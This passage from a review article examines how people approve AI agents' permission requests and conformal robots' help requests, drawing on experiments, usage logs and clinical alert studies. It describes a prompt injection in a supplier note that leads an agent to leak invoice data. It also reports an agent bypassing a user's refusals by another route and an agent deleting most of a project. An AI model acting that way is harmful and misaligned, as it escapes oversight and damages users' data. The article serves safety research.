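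Comparing early and late answers within a session would help only a little. Zhang and colleagues included the trial number in their statistical model, but they report results with it held at its average. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people saw the right answer each time, so improvement with practice might hide any fatigue. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) point out that people may also adapt as they learn what an AI is good at, so accuracy measured in the first hour may not hold later.

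No one has tested whether frequent requests make people careless when they choose from a conformal set. A direct test would randomly assign people to agents that ask at different rates, have the agents ask every group some of the same questions, and compare the answers to those questions. For now, the evidence for the claim has to come from other kinds of request, mainly approval prompts.

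## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when software agents ask permission for each action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving actions without examining them. Turan assumed the same when simulating a reviewer who tires.

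Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported the same drift. They said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Such accounts can't show how many harmful actions people approve, or whether they would have caught those actions when fresh. To measure that, researchers have to include requests that people ought to refuse, as three studies from 2026 did.

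### One dangerous command per session

The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Approving the prompt did no damage, because only its text had changed.

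The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A tester late in a session was thus less than a third as likely to refuse, but load explains only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept to their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. They would still have missed 874, or 96% of the commands they actually missed. This may understate the effect of load somewhat, since "early" covers an unspecified number of prompts and testers may pay more attention to the very first. Even so, the early rate is far below what the simulations assumed. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first and, however tired, never catches less than 20%, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught when they were fresh.

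It is also uncertain how much of the decline the prompts caused. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the planted command appeared, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts before it did. If 100 testers had, the 95% confidence interval for their 5% rate would run from about 2% to 11%. With 40 testers, it would reach 17%.

If the vendor did not assign the number of prompts at random, the late group may also have had a larger share of careless testers, because someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and so may see more of them before the dangerous one. Suppose that each tester's attention stays constant, and that half the testers are fairly careful and catch 30% of dangerous commands while the other half are careless and catch 4%, for an average of 17%. For the late group to catch only 5%, about 96% of it would have to be careless testers. Selection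 that strong seems unlikely, so the prompts probably did cause some of the decline, but weaker selection could account for part of it.

It also seems unlikely that the late commands were harder to recognise, because an automatic classifier did equally well on the same commands at every session length.

The absolute figures may not apply in other settings. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone who considers an environment disposable has little reason to refuse anything. Developers whose own files are at risk might catch more than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a tired developer. Both influences were present throughout a session, so they cast less doubt on the decline than on the overall rate.

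Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it isn't clear whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just more inclined to approve everything. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the late testers had refused prompts at random at that rate, they would have caught about 3% of the planted commands, close to the 5% they did catch.

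### The classifier and its critics

Anthropic ran the study to compare human review with auto mode, in which the classifier checks each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943 (89.6%). Testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command that the classifier missed (5%) than one it blocked (15%).

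Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands the classifier blocked during the study, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), a study by outside researchers, notes that Anthropic had reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones in real use. The study tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a substantially higher miss rate, partly because the classifier did not check file edits. The test predates the August version, which Anthropic strengthened after attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

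The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the finding about people, writing that confirmation fatigue is real. He also points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for independent confirmation of a separate set of tests, in which attackers hid instructions in material the agent read. *Measuring the Permission Gate* does not dispute the finding about people either, but neither source repeats the experiment.

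### Fewer prompts and less blocking

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software and found that those who saw fewer prompts refused fewer of the actions they ought to have refused. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent prompts caused careless approval.

Each person supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which involved email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the person had assigned. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. They included buying a lounge pass, reading the person's private messages and posting publicly that the person was travelling. Whenever the assistant asked about an action, everyone saw the same plain-language description of it.

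One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It allowed eight necessary ones and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules in advance. Each person chose whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act when a step involved spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, or reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

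| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that saw everything. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) after adjustment for the actions and their order. The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the screened group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

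The rules let few unrequested actions run automatically. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked them about most of these actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions it carried out in this group, people had approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically. The approval rate for each of the seven actions was higher than in the other groups. For reading private messages, it was 74%, compared with 35% among people who saw every action.

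Part of that difference comes from who saw the prompts. Ten people had already ruled out access to private information, so the assistant never asked them about it, and the people it did ask were presumably more willing to say yes. But this can't explain the lower blocking overall, because that measure includes every unrequested action for every person, including the 31 actions that "never" rules stopped.

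The result complicates the idea that fewer prompts bring better scrutiny, because people approved the remaining requests more often. But the designs differed in more than the number of prompts. People who wrote rules had spent time thinking about permissions, had watched some actions run without a prompt, and may have felt that their rules already protected them. They may also have seen a request as the assistant following their instructions, since they had chosen "ask". Yan compares the designs as wholes and does not claim to know why approvals rose.

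The screened group gives a closer test of prompt frequency, although Yan did not design it as one. Its members judged the same seven unrequested actions as the people who saw everything, but a model had removed eight harmless prompts. They approved slightly more of the seven, 46% compared with 40%, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. They spent about 12 seconds per prompt compared with 8, but the removed prompts may have been the quick ones. They also knew that a model had screened the actions, which could have made them less careful and hidden a benefit from fewer prompts.

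A benefit might also appear only with more requests. Nobody in Yan's study answered more than 18, and the session took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's low figure comes from testers who had seen at least 50 prompts.

Some of the approvals were probably not careless. Among people who saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, as did everyone in the rules group who saw the request. The call went beyond the task, but many people would welcome it. Yan's measure of blocking therefore reflects both inattention and willingness to accept extra help, whereas few developers would knowingly welcome a dangerous command.

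The assignment was also flawed. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was smaller. This extra recruitment did not create the result, which was already present in the original random sample. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 25 points lower than in the group that saw everything, with an interval of 10 to 40 points.

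### What a person can see in the request

People may also approve harmful actions because the prompt doesn't reveal the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive person would approve the request unless they knew where the file's contents came from.

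Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, six harmless and six harmful. Twenty people saw each version of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
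| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Everyone answered the same number of requests, so workload can't explain the differences. People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. However, there were only 12 requests, and half of them were harmful. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising that information gave a further gain of about 8 points after adjustment, but this is less certain because the interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

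Coding agents present the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that their prompts show a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Someone who approves running a script called setup.py, for example, authorises whatever code it contains. This difficulty is less likely to explain the misses in Anthropic's study, where the command was supposed to be clearly dangerous, but some testers may still not have understood it. Anthropic doesn't report the results by programming experience.

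### Four explanations from the laboratory

Psychologists have studied several processes that could make someone approve a harmful request, and each suggests a different way to restore attention.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions, but it fell less when the warning's appearance changed. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation over a five-day working week and found that attention partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps, they also found that people heeded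 the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

If habituation starts with the second warning, it could have affected Anthropic's testers well before the fiftieth prompt. They may even have been habituated before the experiment began. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them. Habituation could help explain both the low early rate and the later decline.

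Vigilance declines with the time a person has spent watching for something. Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank clock face. Twelve times every half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

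That decline is too small to account for Anthropic's result. Mackworth's observers went from catching 84% of the jumps to 72%, a loss of about one-seventh. The same proportional loss would take Anthropic's testers from 17% to about 15%. The tasks also differ, because Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, while a permission prompt stops the work until someone answers.

The third explanation is that people miss rare things even when they look for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

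Later studies support the effect but differ on its cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of these misses happened because people pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. People caught most of their errors when they could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that in harder searches, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

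The effect also appears in experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%.

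A single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones is a rare target of this kind. But people in these experiments still caught about 70% of the rarest targets, and searching was their only task. For Anthropic's testers, each prompt interrupted their coding, and they may not have examined most of the commands.

That possibility fits the fourth explanation, about alarms that are usually false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted people with alarms while they worked on a task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten people responded to a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were real. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

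If people decide in the same way whether to read a permission prompt, and one prompt in 50 is dangerous, they will read about 2% of prompts. This is the only one of the four explanations with laboratory results near a catch rate of 5%. It could also explain why fresh testers did badly, if they expected a coding agent's commands to be safe. Both points are conjecture, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers read the commands.

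| Explanation | Grows with | What should restore attention |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Prompts that look alike | Changing how they look, or time away from them |
| Declining vigilance | Time spent on the task | A break |
| Rare targets | Rarity of harmful requests, even if the person examines each one | A larger share of harmful requests |
| Unreliable alarms | Share of prompts that turn out to be needless | Removing the needless prompts |

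By the fiftieth prompt, Anthropic's testers had seen more prompts that looked alike, worked for longer, gone longer without meeting anything dangerous, and learned that the prompts were usually unnecessary. The study can't separate these influences. An experiment could separate them by changing one at a time, for example by giving two groups 50 prompts each but making 2% dangerous for one group and 20% for the other. Recording whether people opened a command's details would help show whether they looked and missed a rare danger or didn't look because they had learned that the prompts were unreliable.

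### Applying the results to conformal requests

A conformal robot's requests differ most from routine permission prompts in how often they are needed. In KnowNo's kitchen, the robot's first choice would have been wrong in roughly 37% to 57% of the cases it asked about. In Anthropic's study, testers encountered one planted command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

This difference should protect a kitchen robot's user from the effect of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues' observers missed only 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. Vigilance should matter less too, since the user doesn't have to watch the robot to notice that it has a question. The user could still become habituated if every question has the same format, even though the content changes from bowls to drinks to drawers.

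The alarm experiments suggest that inattention could bring the share of correct plans well below the 85% target. A user who examined every request carefully would correct 25 of the robot's mistakes in every 100 kitchen tasks, and 87% of plans would be correct. Suppose the user instead examines a share of requests equal to the need rate and always answers those correctly, but accepts the robot's first choice on the rest. With a need rate of 37%, the user would overlook about 16 of those 25 mistakes, and 71% of plans would be correct. With a need rate of 57%, the user would overlook about 11, and 76% of plans would be correct. Both results are better than the 62% expected if the user always accepted the robot's first choice.

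The same assumption changes the cost of over-asking. Take the invented agent from the discussion of tiring reviewers, which makes 100 decisions a day, would get 21 wrong on its own, and refers the least certain ones first. This time the reviewer never tires:

| Requests | Need rate | Agent's errors left | Errors the reviewer overlooks | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 21 | 0 | 21 |
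| 20 | 50% | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 40 | 38% | 6 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| 60 | 30% | 3 | 12.6 | 15.6 |
| 80 | 25% | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 21% | 0 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

The first 20 requests prevent five failures, and the next 80 prevent none. Each needless request gives the reviewer less reason to read the others, so the reviewer examines a smaller share of the requests that matter. Accuracy therefore falls as the agent asks more often, as in the simulations, but the cause is the lower need rate. An agent that asked just as often, but only about doubtful decisions, would keep the reviewer's attention.

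The need rate falls as ε gets smaller, so a user who sets a very strict target for a good model would probably behave more like Anthropic's testers. Methods that remove needless questions, such as introspective planning, would spare the user some interruptions and also improve the answers to the questions that remain.

Evidence is mixed on whether people adjust to how often an agent's requests are necessary. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated assistant sometimes asked for data that the task didn't need. The share of people who chose "share always" dropped from about 83% to 74%, so seeing these mistakes made some people more cautious. But about 90% still shared unneeded data in at least some scenarios.

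In Yan's study, screening raised the share of prompts about unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, and people did not refuse more of them. But the participants never learned which actions had been unrequested, and ten prompts may be too few to notice a pattern. A robot's user gets clearer feedback in some tasks, such as when they see the robot put the wrong bowl in the microwave.

A high need rate also doesn't guarantee that people judge independently. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports a study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of 50 data analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst made four choices about method. For each choice, the researchers had told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the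 50% expected if it had no influence. When the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

Four decisions are too few to cause fatigue, and participants didn't have to spot rare dangers among routine requests. Taking the agent's advice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But a coding agent that is unsure which of three repairs will work would ask users for similar judgements. If it argues for its first choice, or just lists it first, many users may accept it even if the agent rarely asks.

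## Records from systems in use

Logs from ordinary use show people doing their own work, and they cover far more people than any of the experiments. But they contain no deliberately planted dangerous commands, so it is harder to tell a careless approval from a correct one.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and concluded that many users were probably approving by reflex. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

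Users refused 7% of permission prompts at the start of the five months and 3% at the end, but this doesn't show that they became less careful. Anthropic released new models in that time, and a model that proposes fewer bad commands gives users less to refuse. Auto mode also became available in March, so the people who still answered prompts in August may have differed from those who answered them before.

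The figure for plans shows that users don't accept everything, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Another Anthropic analysis found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Someone who cares about the design of a program may have no opinion on which command runs its tests. KnowNo's questions often concern what the person wants, so in this respect they are more like plans than permission prompts.

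*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. These people could approve routine requests at a glance and still stop the dangerous ones, but the survey can't confirm that they succeed, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that many don't.

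### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten harmful ones, and two users each refuse 30. One refuses all ten harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 harmless requests and approves every harmful one. Both have an approval rate of 97%. In general, if a share $p$ of requests are harmful, the overall refusal rate is

$$R = p\,r_{\text{harmful}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{harmless}},$$

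where the two $r$ terms are the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. When $p$ is small, $R$ depends almost entirely on the harmless requests. An approval rate of 97% proves that harmful requests got through only if more than 3% of the requests were harmful.

The true share may be lower. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its coding agent, Codex, internally. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and needs approval to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead and refused seven, or about 1%. If 1% of Claude Code's requests for approval were for harmful actions, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 99%, more than real users do.

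To find out whether people are careless, researchers need the approval rate for harmful requests alone, so someone has to identify those requests. One way to look for them is to run OpenAI's reviewing agent on actions that users have already approved. When Trębacz and colleagues did this, the agent accepted 99.1% of the actions. The other 0.9% could be mistakes by the users or by the agent, and a person would have to examine them to find out.

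Anthropic had a model rate how harmful the worst actions were in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

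So serious harm does occur under manual approval, but these percentages don't measure how often users approve actions carelessly. They leave out every session that the safety system didn't flag, and users chose their own mode. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a rule the user had written earlier, without anyone seeing a prompt.

A log of answers would be more informative for a conformal robot, because its requests are so often necessary. The right answers to the calibration tasks are known, so the operator can count how often the robot's first choice is wrong on the tasks where it would ask. Suppose this share, the need rate, is 37%, the low estimate for KnowNo's kitchen. A user who takes the first option in 97% of requests rejects it in only 3%, and so accepts a wrong plan in at least 34% of requests. This holds only if the need rate at home is similar to the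 rate in calibration.

### When people turn the requests off

A user who is tired of answering can also stop the agent from asking. In August, Anthropic reported how often users of Claude Code had done so:

| What users had done | How common |
|---|---|
| Written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Bypassed all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, at least once | 62% of users |
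| Started work with all prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow every shell command, and another 43% for rules that allow any command starting with a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. These could be percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, or only of users who wrote rules, in which case about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

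Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One settings file permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent without the usual restrictions. Other users switched to a mode with no sandbox at all. The researchers attribute these choices to frustration with approving mundane commands.

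Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while they work. They point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that the products have no principled way to narrow those permissions again.

For a conformal robot, turning off requests removes a premise of the guarantee, because the robot then carries out its first choice however many options are in the set. If the user turns requests off for a share $s$ of typical tasks, then

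$$P(\text{success}) = (1-s)\,P_{\text{asking}} + s\,P_{\text{alone}}.$$

In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the robot got 87% of plans right when it could ask for help and 62% when it couldn't. If the user turned off help requests for more than 8% of tasks, success would fall below the 85% target, even if the user answered every remaining request correctly. In Claude Code, 25% of sessions start with prompts off. If requests were off for the same share of the robot's tasks, about 81% of its plans would be correct.

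On the affected tasks, turning requests off gives the same result as always accepting the first choice, so a user who approves everything anyway saves time and loses no accuracy. The operator can also detect disabled requests more easily than rubber-stamping, because the settings file shows that they are off, while an approval log doesn't show whether anyone read the requests.

The loss is smaller if people turn requests off mainly where the agent is reliable or mistakes do little harm. Some people seem to consider this, since 82% of the practitioners surveyed said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But a rule that turns off requests for Python commands applies to every such command, even when the agent is uncertain, so it removes necessary requests as well as needless ones.

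*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what a command would do. Some reports involved both. One person turned off delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

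The reports can't show how much riskier it is to turn prompts off, because nobody counted the sessions that ended without damage. The 80 reports with prompts off are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start that way, but this comparison is too rough to show that turning prompts off makes little difference. The reports cover 13 products, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness that had not demonstrably hurt anyone. People who report damage also may not mention their settings.

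### Automatic approval and interruptions

Some users who turn prompts off still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop.

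Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch for problems. The figures fit this but have other possible explanations. A user who approves each step can refuse a command without interrupting, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people supervised no more closely. The data also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have worked this way from the start.

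Claude classified 500,000 of users' interruptions. Of these, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help to continue alone. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action.

An agent can also ask for help too late, after it has taken an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible.

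Claude Code sometimes stops on its own, and 35% of these stops are to offer a choice between approaches. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Offering a choice between approaches resembles a conformal robot's request for help more than a permission prompt does, but Anthropic doesn't report how often people choose well.

### Which overrides were justified

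Hospitals have a longer record of how people respond to frequent requests. Their prescribing software warns doctors about problems with a drug order, such as when the patient is allergic to the drug or the dose is too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can override the alert and continue. Carelessly dismissing an alert has the same effect as carelessly granting a coding agent permission, because the original action goes ahead in both cases.

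*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses judged whether overrides were appropriate by comparing the doctors' stated reasons with the patients' records and with criteria drawn from published guidelines and clinical experience. Reasons such as "will monitor" or "patient has tolerated this before" could justify an override if the records supported them. Depending on the study, they judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

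The override rate is a poor guide to whether doctors were right to override the alerts. In one study, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, judged both the alert and the response in 382 cases from an emergency department in Seoul:

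| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors responded appropriately in 92.4% of cases, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have done so in about 93%, because 354 of the 382 alerts were irrelevant. The high rate therefore doesn't show that doctors were paying attention. They wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%), and this figure corresponds to the approval rate for harmful requests.

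This figure is rough because it rests on only 28 relevant alerts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 72%. Park and colleagues also chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, and the software displayed them without requiring a click, so some doctors may not have noticed them. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on which responses were appropriate.

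Their study also found a fault in the logs. The software had recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded because the doctor withdrew the order, but patients' records showed that in about 155 of those cases a doctor placed the same order again within 48 hours. A refusal in a coding agent's log could be similarly misleading. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals.

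Even reviewers who check records carefully judge the decision, not how much attention the doctor paid to the alert. By these criteria, a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant alert without reading it has responded appropriately, and the habit does harm only when a relevant alert appears.

### More alerts and fewer responses

If people answer less carefully when requests are frequent, those who receive more alerts should respond to a smaller share of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested this with records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

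Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

A 30% relative drop in the acceptance rate with each extra reminder is large enough to cancel the benefit of adding one. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, that is 0.60 accepted per visit. With four reminders, the rate would fall to 14% and the clinician would accept 0.56. With five, the rate would be about 10% and the clinician would accept 0.49. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. If the extra reminders cause the drop, many clinicians were already getting so many that another would reduce the total they act on,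 much as extra requests increased failures in the simulations of reviewers who tire.

The records can't establish that cause. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom fewer of the reminders were useful. The analysis adjusted for the average number of illnesses per patient, but not for everything that could matter. Clinicians may also be right to ignore a repeated reminder about something they have already dealt with. There were more than a million reminders, so the researchers could not check which overrides were justified.

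Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by tracking six new reminders after their introduction. Only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. These results are only weak evidence against habituation, because most of these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a new alert about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

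The results best fit the unreliable-alarm explanation, in which people respond less because so many alerts are needless. A hospital could test this by removing needless alerts. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital that did so, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But the rate could fall by that much without any change in attention. Suppose pharmacists originally overrode 93 of 100 alerts and accepted seven. If the hospital removed 50 of the 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

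Few researchers have made that kind of comparison. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only three that reported whether overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other causes.

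This would be an improvement if researchers calculate the rate for relevant alerts separately. In Park and colleagues' data, the rate for all alerts would barely have changed if the doctors had stopped reading them. A measure of decline also cannot identify people who were inattentive from the start, as many of Anthropic's testers probably were.

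## Guarantees that count human error

Usage logs rarely show whether an answer was right, so they can't supply the help accuracy a in the bound 1 − ε − h(1 − a). An operator can measure a with planted cases, requests with known right answers mixed among the real ones. The guarantee then rests on measured accuracy instead of the assumption that people always answer correctly.

### Choosing coverage from a measured accuracy

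Suppose a person answers 59 planted requests and gets them all right. Their true accuracy $p$ may still be below 100%. The chance of 59 right answers in a row is $p^{59}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.95, so the 95% lower confidence limit on their accuracy, written $a_L$, is about 0.95. For $n$ right answers out of $n$, the limit is $0.05^{1/n}$. One mistake in 59 answers lowers the limit to 0.92, and a limit of 0.99 takes 299 right answers without a mistake.

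The operator then builds the prediction sets at a stricter error level ε′, chosen so that

$$\varepsilon' + h(\varepsilon')\,(1-a_L)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here h(ε′) is the help rate at the stricter level, which the operator can measure on unlabelled tasks. The table applies this to the grid-world agent in *CoFineLLM*, with $a_L$ = 0.95. That agent may ask several questions in a mission, so $a_L$ is again the share of missions in which the person answers every question correctly, among missions with at least one question.

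| Coverage (1 − ε′) | Missions with a question | Highest failure rate, ε′ + h(1 − $a_L$) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 11.5% |
| 95% | 50.2% | 7.5% |
| 96% | 61.7% | 7.1% |

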